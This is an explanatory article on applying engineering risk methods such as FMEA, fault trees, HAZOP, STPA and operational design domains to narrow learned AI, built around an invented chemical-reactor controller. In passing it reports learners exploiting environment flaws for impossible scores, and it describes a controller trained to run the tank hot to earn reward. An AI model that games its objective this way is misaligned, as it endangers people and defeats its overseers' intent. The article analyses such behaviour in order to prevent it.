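# How engineering risk methods handle hazards from narrow, highly capable AI

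## Narrow AI and the engineering risk process

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software built or deployed for one task, or a few closely related ones, however well it performs them. Common examples are programs that play Go, predict the shapes of proteins or drive cars. Most modern systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules an engineer wrote. As these systems move into vehicles, factories and laboratories, they come under safety engineering, the discipline that railways, aviation and nuclear power use to decide whether a machine is safe enough to run. Its methods suit machines whose designers know what each part will do. It is less clear how well they suit a machine that does its task better than its designers could, using means they did not foresee.

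### Breadth and skill

A narrow AI system can be highly skilled, because breadth and skill vary separately. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose grading AI systems on both. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They grade skill by comparison with people who can already do the task. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rated ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as general and "emerging", meaning about level with an unskilled person or somewhat better.

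Narrowness doesn't limit how skilled an AI system can be or how varied the situations it meets are. In this table, AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is narrow and exceptional, and its successor AlphaZero is narrow and superhuman. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, more accurately than the most capable scientists according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers general-purpose AI and excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow, although they perform their single task on roads where almost anything can turn up.

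The boundary of the narrow column is debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth in five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticise Morris and colleagues for treating it as an either-or property. Morris and colleagues put a 2021 version of the protein program AlphaFold in the narrow column, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting where small molecules bind. The versions differ, but so do the criteria, since Morris and colleagues classify a system by what it does now and the report considers what someone could adapt it to do. Present use is probably the better guide for a safety engineer, because the harm depends heavily on what the output controls.

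That criterion also fits the way many specialised products are now built. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that AI applications often depend on a large language model (a general system for generating text) that another company owns and maintains. A tool for sorting medical notes may have one job, while the model underneath it can also write poems and computer code. The product is then narrow only in how it is used. It has abilities the job doesn't require, and the company that owns the model may update it without notice.

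Carchidi (2026) writes in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a New Lines Institute policy report, that the old labels "narrow" and "general" now "appear quaint". That is fair about models but less convincing about uses, and Carchidi's own recommendations include a research institute for one specific application area. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

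Highly skilled narrow systems often use search or learning to find solutions their designers did not anticipate, which the literature calls creativity. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes programs that search for novel ways to reach a given objective, often surprising their programmers. The programmers know the goal but cannot easily follow how the program reaches it. Creativity in this sense implies no intention or awareness. A learner that gets impossible scores by exploiting a flaw in its environment does not "know" that it is breaking the rules, as Williams and Yampolskiy put it; it does what the objective specifies. Buyers also want this creativity, because a program for designing molecules would be of little use if it proposed only the molecules its chemists already had in mind.

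### Faults, failures and a kettle

An electric kettle illustrates the basic vocabulary, most of which follows Khlaaf. The kettle has a switch that cuts the power when steam reaches it.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a kettle's heating element staying on after the water has boiled. Risk combines the likelihood of harm from that hazard with how severe that harm would be, so a small chance of a house fire may be a greater risk than a large chance of a ruined kettle. A fault is a defect in the system, such as switch contacts that have welded together. A failure occurs when the system no longer performs a required function within its limits. The welded contacts can go unnoticed until the water boils and the kettle fails to switch off.

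Random and systematic failures call for different treatment. A switch whose contacts wear out fails at random. The manufacturer cannot predict when a particular switch will fail, but can measure the failure rate by testing a thousand of them. Suppose instead that steam reaches the switch only when the kettle's lid is closed. Every kettle of that model will then keep boiling whenever the lid is left open. This failure is systematic, and replacing the switch or adding a second one beside it will not prevent it. Khlaaf cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or some similar factor removes the cause of a systematic failure. A printed warning to close the lid would be a change of documentation. Software failures are systematic because programs do not wear out.

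### The loop

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, lists the methods of safety engineering as hazard analysis, risk reduction, safety integrity, verification and validation, and safety cases. It names IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment, as one of the main standards. Standards differ in how they divide the work, but the process is broadly a loop of six steps, which can be illustrated with software that drives a car on motorways.

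Engineers start by defining what the system is for, what belongs to it and the conditions under which it will run. A driving system, for example, might be defined for use on motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf notes that being safe there does not justify using it on city streets or in storms. Deciding what belongs to the system takes judgement. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), who draw lessons for AI from past industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*, would include the developer's review procedures, incentives and management as well as the software.

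Next comes the search for hazards, for instance that the car drifts towards a lane in which another car is travelling. Each hazard then gets an estimate of likelihood and of severity. Khlaaf's scheme multiplies the two into an index, and where no figures exist it allows words, from "frequent" down to "improbable". The engineers compare the result with the risk they are prepared to tolerate. (How far up the severity scale narrow AI can reach, and whether it can cause a catastrophe at all, is a dispute of its own.)

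If the risk is too high, the best remedy is a redesign that removes the hazard. Failing that, engineers add a safety function, a separate means of making the hazardous event rarer or milder, and set it a reliability target. IEC 61508 grades these targets as safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, which Khlaaf explains in terms of the probability that the function fails when something calls on it. Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. If a car drifts towards an occupied lane ten times a year, and a separate lane guard fails on one demand in a thousand, then

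10 × 0.001 = 0.01 unguarded drifts per car per year,

or one in a century. Across a fleet of 10,000 cars it is a hundred a year, which is why the tolerable figure has to come from the whole deployment and not from one vehicle.

The next step is verification. Kroll and colleagues make the customary distinction that verification checks whether the engineers built the system right, while validation checks whether they built the right system. After release, engineers monitor the system to check their estimates against events. Williams and Yampolskiy, for example, estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner would do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, but added in a footnote that a similar machine had tangled itself in the hair of a person asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to help. After a finding like that, the engineers return to the list of hazards, and sometimes to the definition of the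 system.

### What the loop takes for granted

The engineering risk process depends on four assumptions: that designers specify behaviour in advance, that parts fail at known rates, that someone can list the operating conditions, and that correct operation is safe. A pump or a relay mostly meets these assumptions, but a learned component makes each one harder to meet, for a different reason.

In classical practice, as Lee and colleagues describe it, engineers design to precise requirements, then use tests and proofs to show that the system behaves as specified. Khlaaf points out that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so the design is a weaker guide to behaviour. Reading the program does not help much. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) judge traditional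 methods ill-suited to learned components because those methods work from design documents or code. Many narrow learned systems always return the same output for the same input once training has stopped, but nobody has an account of their outputs for untried inputs.

The same point undermines the assumption about failure rates. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a system in which a learned detector has to spot a sign in a series of images. The safety analysis assumes a constant probability of missing the sign in any one image and treats the misses as random. Yet the paper acknowledges that the detector is deterministic and its behaviour systematic, so in the worst case it misses the sign consistently. Suppose the miss rate is 1 in 100 per image and there are five images of the same sign. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five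 is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, but if whatever hid the sign in the first image is still there in the other four, the chance stays close to one in a hundred.

Listing the operating conditions is hard for any complex machine. Kroll and colleagues stress that a test against a specification covers only the scenarios that someone thought of, such as fog in front of a car's camera, which engineers do simulate. Learned components add distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the situations the system meets in use. The problem predates today's AI. Williams and Yampolskiy recall the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which estimated the properties of the plant they were running and retuned themselves as they went. Some worked steadily for a long time, burst into oscillation and then settled again. During the steady period, which few people would think to list as a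 dangerous condition, the signals varied too little to keep the estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted until the controller lost control of the plant. The oscillation then made the signals vary enough for the estimates to recover.

System-safety engineers reject the belief that correct operation is safe, though much everyday testing relies on it. Khlaaf gives the example of a requirement that an automated car take up the appropriate lane for a turn. A car can meet this requirement and still force another driver to brake hard. A separate safety requirement therefore forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone travelling at a legal speed brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Kroll and colleagues likewise hold that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended. Safety requirements are harder to write for a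 creative system, because whoever writes them has to foresee routes to the goal that the designers did not.

Researchers disagree about whether these strains call for new methods or better use of the old ones. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that the intelligence and creativity of some deployed AI bring "unique dangers that traditional risk analysis does not cover". They would keep conventional safeguards and, for systems above a threshold on their own scales, add the security measures used against a weak human adversary. Kroll and colleagues argue instead that real AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment" and that it is a mistake to think safety must start from scratch. Khlaaf blames much of the trouble on poorly chosen methods, especially hardware techniques that assume random failures, but concedes that tolerable risk is hard to set for learned models and that many of the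 usual ways of building confidence in software do not apply to them.

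## Finding hazards: failed parts and faulty control

Engineers have two main ways to search for hazards. They can work out how each part of a machine might break, or how each decision that controls the machine might be wrong. The second method becomes more important when the machine has learned components, because a learned controller can cause an accident even when no part has broken.

Four common methods are easiest to compare on a single example, so this section uses an invented chemical plant. The plant runs a reaction in a stirred tank, and cold river water flows through a jacket around the tank to carry off the heat. The reaction speeds up as the tank warms, which releases more heat and warms the tank further. Above a certain temperature, the water can't remove heat fast enough to prevent what chemists call a runaway, and the tank may burst.

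A learned controller reads the tank's temperature, pressure and inflow of raw material, and adjusts the coolant valve every second. Its developers trained it by trial and error in a simulator, where it gained points for making product and lost points for using water. Two separate shutdown channels, each with its own thermometer and relay, cut off the raw material if the tank reaches 90°C. An operator watches a screen and sets the day's production target.

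### One part at a time

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and what would follow. They score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a 2022 study of such methods in machine learning, describes the last step, in which the engineers multiply the three scores into a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. Part of the reactor's table might look like this, with invented scores.

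| Part | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's thermometer | Drifts and reads low | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Coolant pump | Seal leaks slowly | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
| Coolant valve | Sticks shut | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Learned controller | Sets too little flow | 9 | ? | 9 | ? |

The thermometer's high ranking is justified because a reading that is a few degrees low raises no alarm, and the controller will undercool the tank for as long as the drift lasts. Fitting a second thermometer and comparing the two every day might lower the detection score from 7 to 2 and the priority number to 64.

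The other rows show why engineers shouldn't rely on the arithmetic. The leaking seal ranks above the stuck valve, although the valve could burst the tank and the seal mostly leaves a puddle. The scores only give an order, so a severity of 10 isn't measurably twice as bad as a severity of 5, and the product of the scores has no clear meaning.

The learned controller is even harder to analyze. Maintenance records show how often valves stick, but engineers have no such record of how often this controller will set too little flow in conditions new to it. If an engineer guesses 2 for occurrence, the priority number is 162 and the controller ranks below the thermometer, while a guess of 6 gives 486 and ranks it far above. "Sets too little flow" also describes only the outcome, not when or why it would happen.

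FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it is weak at finding dangerous combinations. A slow leak and a thermometer that reads low may be dangerous together even if the plant could tolerate either fault alone.

### Combinations and shared causes

Fault tree analysis handles combinations of causes by working backwards from one accident. Engineers write the accident at the top of the tree, here "the tank overheats and the shutdown fails", and ask what could cause it. They join the causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. The tank overheats if the valve sticks, OR the pump stops, OR the controller sets too little flow. The shutdown fails only if channel A fails AND channel B fails.

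The tree also yields numbers. For rare events the probabilities under an OR roughly add up. Under an AND they multiply, provided the events are independent. If each shutdown channel fails once in 1,000 demands , then both fail together with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands. But the channels may have something in common. Perhaps the same technician calibrated both thermometers against a faulty reference. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. If a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from shared causes, and p is the failure probability of one channel, a simple estimate of the joint probability is

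βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β at 5 per cent, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The independent part adds less than one in a million. The small shared part therefore makes the pair about fifty times more likely to fail than the naive figure suggests, and it accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Using different makes of thermometer and different technicians helps a good deal, whereas making each channel a little better at its own job barely helps.

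Now suppose the plant replaces the two relays with two learned models that predict a runaway from sensor readings. Their developers trained both on data from the same simulator, which leaves out the mineral deposits that slowly coat a cooling jacket. When deposits build up in the plant, both models may miss the same warning signs. The joint failure rate is about 5 in 10,000 if β is 50 per cent. If β is 100 per cent, it rises to one in 1,000, the same as for one model alone.

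The evidence on how large the overlap is in practice is not encouraging. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), written by employees of the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, used real-world data to simulate three situations in which several models err together. It found substantial joint risk, particularly where models shared similar algorithms, training data or an underlying general model. A literature review, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), noted that developers commonly combine several networks of similar design to improve accuracy, but none of the papers it covered offered a way to identify common-cause failures among them. One testing tool in the review searches for inputs on which the networks disagree, so it would miss a broken sensor that causes every network to make the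 same error.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers had hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, the classic study of the question, using versions written by human programmers.

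Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random cases and compared their answers with a reference program's.

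Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the million test cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Having had the same teachers at one university does not explain the shared failures, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those, although it failed on only 936 of the million. If the two had failed independently, less than one shared failure would be expected.

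Some of the mistakes were easy for different people to make. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone, and they did not think the specification was to blame.

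Eckhardt and Lee had given that idea a mathematical form in 1985, as *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts in a case study of errors in satellite data. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, one version fails at the rate E[θ], and two separately written versions fail together at the rate

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

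The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 per cent of the situations in the reactor are hard, and each model fails on a tenth of those and never elsewhere. Each model then fails once in 1,000 situations. Even if their developers had no contact, two models fail together once in 10,000 situations, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

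Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misdescribed what they had done. They had tested one small program written by students, and had originally claimed only that the technique may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

A recent repetition also found that programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that voting still helps. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents produced 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. Across a million cases, at least two programs failed together on 429, against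 about 115 expected from independent failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while voting groups of three averaged 131 failures, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. The gain is worthwhile, though independent failures would have brought the average for a group below one.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weak points in the specification, which every agent had read. Training data play much the same part for a learned component, and two models trained in one simulator probably share more than two students with the same handout. Using different kinds of model doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that varied models can still fail together when they all work from the same faulty evidence, such as a reading from one thermometer. For the reactor, it is better to pair a learned model with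 a plain relay that trips at 90°C than with a second learned model, because the relay has no training data to share.

### Khlaaf's objection and the reply

Khlaaf considers two hardware techniques, FMEA and fault trees, unsuitable for AI. Both rely on measured rates of random breakdown. Systematic failures have no such rates, and counting them as if they were random would not uncover the design flaw behind them. Khlaaf adds that a method that focuses on parts misses failures that arise from the system as a whole. Khlaaf also thinks the name "software FMEA" may have misled people in AI, since the method is usually applied to low-level industrial devices such as programmable logic controllers.

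The reactor example supports much of this. The occurrence score for the learned controller was a guess, and no one can look up β for a pair of learned models. But the objection seems to me too strong for fault trees if engineers use them mainly as diagrams and only secondarily for calculation. A tree can include "The controller sets too little flow" without giving it a probability. Engineers can even assume that it will happen eventually, and the tree will then show how much depends on the shutdown.

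The other reply is that a learned controller sits among ordinary machinery. Valves stick and relays burn out at rates that engineers have measured for decades, and the power supply of the computer running the controller can also fail. Khlaaf accepts this and notes that engineers use fault trees and FMEA on control and instrumentation systems to work out how reliable a safety function must be. So the disagreement is mostly about which parts of the plant the methods suit.

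Failed parts and faulty control aren't entirely separate, though, because the controller affects how often the safety hardware is needed. The two relay channels fail together about 5 times in 100,000 demands. A cautious controller that keeps the tank at 70°C might need the shutdown twice a year, which gives one joint failure in about 10,000 years. A controller that has learned to run the tank at 88°C, because a hot reaction makes more product, might need it 200 times a year. The same relays would then let the tank overheat about once a century. An engineer who took the demand rate from the old, conventional controller would get a badly wrong answer from a correct fault tree.

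### Guide words

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what should happen in the plant rather than what could break. A team goes through the plant drawing section by section and states what each section is meant to do, for example that cold water flows through the jacket fast enough to hold the tank at its set temperature. It then applies a list of guide words to that intention to find possible deviations. The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than", and many teams add "early" and "late". The team asks what could cause each deviation and what it would lead to.

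"No flow" and "less flow" lead back to the stuck valve and the leaking pump. "As well as" suggests that water might leak through the jacket into the tank. The most useful phrase here is "more flow", even though it sounds harmless. Too much cooling slows the reaction, so unreacted material builds up in the tank. When the tank warms again, it can all react at once and release more heat than the jacket can remove. An engineer working through a list of broken parts could easily miss this hazard because it can occur when every part is working.

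HAZOP works better on this plant's pipes than on its learned controller. The method looks for deviations from the intended design. A conventional controller's design specifies how far to open the valve at each temperature, so the team can read the intended flow from it. Nobody wrote such a rule for the learned controller. If it shuts off the water for a minute and then opens the valve fully, the team has no design document to check whether this is a deviation or good control. The team can look for deviations from the intended temperature instead, but it will then learn less about how the controller might fail to maintain that temperature.

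### Analysing control

Leveson, who had helped to show that separately written programs fail together, later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on the theory that accidents result from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. This theory is most useful where several automated systems interact. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) divides STPA into four steps.

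The analysts begin with losses, meaning outcomes that somebody wants to avoid. For the reactor, these include an injured worker, a wrecked tank and a spoiled batch. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. Examples are a tank above 90°C and a tank holding more unreacted material than the jacket could handle. They then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the tank must stay below 90°C".

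Next they draw the control structure, a diagram showing what each person or component controls and what information comes back. The operator sets a target for the learned controller, which moves the valve to change the flow of water. Thermometers send readings to the controller and to the operator's screen. The diagram may also include the engineers who retrain the controller and the managers who decide what it is rewarded for.

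In the third step, the analysts use a short list of possible errors to identify the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. For the action "open the coolant valve", they might write the following.

| Type of error | Unsafe control action in the reactor |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The controller leaves the valve shut while the tank heats up |
| The action itself is unsafe | The controller opens the valve fully while raw material enters a cool tank |
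| The timing or order is wrong | The controller waits until 88°C, too late for the jacket to catch up |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller shuts the valve while the far side of the tank is still hot |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The controller that waits until 88°C, for example, scored well in training by letting the tank run hot and cooling it in short bursts, which made more product with less water. The simulator supplied river water at a constant 12°C. In August the real river reaches 22°C, so the bursts remove less heat and the tank passes 90°C, even though the valve, the pump and every thermometer work perfectly. Knowing this, the engineers can give the controller a reading of the water temperature, vary that temperature in training or prevent the controller from waiting beyond 80°C.

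The operator should be analyzed in the same way. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that helps with breast scans, includes among the common causes of human error missing or unclear information and a mistaken understanding of how the system behaves. A reactor operator who has seen the controller bring the tank back down from 88°C a hundred times may well do nothing the next time it gets that hot.

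A good HAZOP team might also have thought of warm river water, but STPA has the advantage of connecting it to the controller's timing, its training and the points it earned for saving water. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say a main reason to use STPA for AI is that an AI system can behave exactly as its training shaped it and still create a hazard. They supply prompts for each part of the control loop, such as the controller's decision rule, its picture of the process and delays in its sensors. They cover a simple loop in normal operation and leave systems of several AI agents to later work.

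STPA doesn't require analysts to predict a controller's strategy, which matters a great deal for Williams and Yampolskiy's claim about creative systems. The analysts could write "too late" in the table without foreseeing the trick of cooling in bursts, because they only had to know what the valve does. However inventive the controller is, it can act on the tank only through that valve, so a short list covers the ways its output can be wrong.

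### Trials on learned systems

STPA is hard to apply inside a learned controller because analysts must be able to identify individual control actions and the reasons for them. In a neural network (the usual form of learned component), those reasons are spread over thousands or millions of numbers. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the first step of the method and replaces much of the rest with experiments.

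Their test case was a simulated delivery drone that had learned by trial and error to fly through a forest. They split its mission into take-off and travel, avoiding obstacles, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they wrote four unsafe control actions, one for each type of error in the reactor table above, and then varied the conditions to see when those actions appeared. The drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs in still air, and every time in a light breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With a cluster of three trees in still air, the rate was 90 per cent. After looking at the flight paths, the researchers attributed most of the failures to steering too weakly or too strongly.

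Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Their figures make me doubt this. With a success rate of 95 per cent, one flight in twenty failed within the supposedly safe limits. Even in still air, the drone came closer to obstacles than the 25-centimetre minimum set at the start of the analysis. The analysis exposed the weakness, but the conclusion was too generous. They planned to retrain the drone in wind but did not report the result, and they state that the method can't guarantee finding every way a loss could occur.

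Researchers have also extended STPA to the development of learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents a version called DeepSTPA, which treats development steps as control actions and breaks the component's work into finer functions. In a comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA took longer and was more complicated. The result is not very surprising, as the paper says, because a diagram with more control actions will yield more unsafe ones. DeepSTPA's inventors also evaluated it themselves, and finding more hazards does not necessarily make an analysis better.

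*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) provides better evidence on the older methods. Participants applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to safety-critical software. STPA users scored 12 per cent higher on effectiveness than FMEA users and 21 per cent higher than fault tree users, but they took 22 minutes longer than FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than fault tree users. Participants found no method significantly easier to use or understand. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, an older method that starts from what each function of a system should do. These results concern software in general. I expect STPA's advantage over FMEA to be larger for learned components, but the experiment didn't test that.

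Engineers in industry can use these methods together. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), published by the US road safety agency NHTSA, applied HAZOP, FMEA and STPA to a function that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. It produced 5 safety goals for the vehicle, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones. All 73 requirements came from the STPA process, but the totals don't show how many of them a team using only the older methods, HAZOP and FMEA, would have written.

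### Imagination

STPA gives analysts a good set of questions, but they still have to think of the answers. In the reactor example, the list of errors led analysts to "too late", but it took someone who knew the plant to connect that to river water warming up in August.

The analysts also choose where to draw the system's boundary. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports an FMEA and an STPA at each of three scopes for the development of a text-to-image system, and warns that the choice of scope can change the results drastically. If the reactor's analysts include only the tank and its controller, they will probably never ask who decided to deduct points for water.

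Hong and colleagues tried using a language model, GPT-4o, to help analysts consider more possibilities. For an application that recommends hiking trails, they used the model to list 20 groups of people with a stake in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would not have thought of some of them, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. This is a promising way to start an analysis, but they had no independent list of the application's real hazards to check against, so we can't tell how many the model missed. A language model may also miss the same hazards as the people whose writing it learned from, which is another form of the common-cause problem.

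How much imagination analysts need depends on what the AI system can do. The reactor controller operates one valve, whereas a program that designs molecules for a drug company has a much wider range of outputs. Its control action is "propose a molecule", and the row for actions that are themselves unsafe would read "proposes a toxic molecule". That entry is true but nearly useless, because there are vastly more possible molecules than anyone could list, and the dangerous ones may look like nothing the chemists have seen. Analysts can still use STPA to examine the program's surroundings, such as who checks a proposal before the laboratory makes the molecule. Williams and Yampolskiy's worry about creativity therefore applies more to systems with many possible outputs than to those that turn a single valve, however skilled either may be.

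Often no one performs the analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who build complex systems, advise on them or teach the subject. They found that formal hazard analysis was used mainly in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere people thought it too slow for software that changes every few weeks, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them could create legal liability. Teams also struggled to break a learned system into components they could examine. Eight interviews are too few to measure how common these problems are. The researchers had approached 37 people, and several may have declined because they found the subject too sensitive to discuss.

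### Likelihood

STPA also differs from FMEA in that it doesn't consider how likely a failure is, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* notes. Analysts assume the worst case, so they list an unsafe control action even if it would happen only once in the life of the plant.

There is a good argument for leaving out the occurrence score. The score for the learned controller was invented, and an invented low score could have led the engineers to ignore the hazard that mattered most. The drawback is that engineers have no occurrence scores to help them choose when the analysis produces fifty hazards and the plant has money to deal with five. Hong and colleagues had fifty hazards and chose three to work on.

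Some nuclear engineers combine the two approaches, using STPA to find unsafe control actions and fault trees to show how these combine with hardware failures to cause an accident. For the reactor, "the controller waits until 88°C in warm-water conditions" would become an event in the tree, joined by an AND gate to the failure of both relays. The engineers have measured failure rates for the relays and records of the number of hot days in August, but they don't know how often the controller waits too long on such a day. They can find out only by running the controller with warm water, in the simulator or in the plant.

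## Defining safe operating conditions

The reactor's engineers can switch control of the valve to a simpler controller whenever the river is warmer than 18°C, so they don't have to find out how the learned controller behaves in warm water. This kind of restriction suits learned components because engineers can keep a component inside its limits without knowing why it fails beyond them. But someone has to define the limits, and the system or its operator has to detect when conditions have crossed them.

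### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. The term comes from automated driving. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road safety regulator NHTSA to the robotaxi company Waymo, defines it to include limits on weather, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features. Part of a hypothetical robotaxi's ODD might look like this.

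| Condition | Limit | How the operator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets of one city | Satellite positioning and the map |
| Rain | Under 10 mm an hour | Weather service and a sensor on the car |
| Road works | None in the car's lane | The city's list of permits, then signs and cones |
| Standing water | None deeper than 10 cm | Cameras, which show the surface but not the depth |

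Operators can easily check a car's location, but not the depth of water on the road. When they can't measure a condition directly, they have to restrict something they can measure, such as rainfall, and leave a margin. A rainfall limit will keep the cars off many dry streets, and it will miss water from a burst main or a high tide.

A domain can also be limited to part of the year. Waymo began service in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing its cars in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The limits matter more when nobody is at the wheel. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving within its permitted area or conditions and must reach a safe stop without a driver's help, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School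 Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Khlaaf proposes extending the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. A stated domain gives analysts a definite set of conditions to search for hazards and prompts them to ask how the system might end up outside those conditions.

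Defining safe operating conditions works well for a reactor, because an engineer can describe its surroundings with measurements such as temperature and volume. It helps less with a program that designs molecules. A chemist can restrict the program to one disease and one family of compounds, but such restrictions mostly limit its inputs, and the danger lies in the molecules it produces.

### Hazards with nothing broken

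The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 deals with electronic systems that malfunction. A car can also be dangerous when its electronics do exactly what their designers intended, and the industry wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448, for that case. It appeared in 2022 under the title "Safety of the intended functionality". (ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products, cover neighbouring ground.)

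ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of weakness. The designers may have specified the wrong behaviour, for instance by telling a car to slow down for deep water when it should stop. Or a component may perform too poorly to carry out a sound specification, like a camera that can't detect orange cones against a low sun. Either weakness can remain harmless for years until a triggering condition, such as the low sun, exposes it.

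Engineers then sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely, which gives four areas:

- Known and safe: the car stops for a red light in daylight, and the engineers have tested it.
- Known and unsafe: the engineers have found that the car misses cones against a low sun.
- Unknown and unsafe: the car would mishandle a scenario that nobody has thought of or met.
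- Unknown and safe: nobody has considered the scenario, but the car would cope.

Engineers aim to shrink both unsafe areas until the remaining risk is reasonable. For a known unsafe scenario, they can improve the component, change the specified behaviour or exclude the scenario from the domain. They then test again, and if the car passes, the scenario moves to the known and safe area.

Engineers have to find unknown unsafe scenarios before they can fix them. Analysts search with methods such as STPA, and testers use simulation, test tracks and long drives on public roads. There are far too many scenarios to test them all. Ten conditions with five possible values each make 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every *pair* of values, but they may still miss a hazard that needs three conditions at once.

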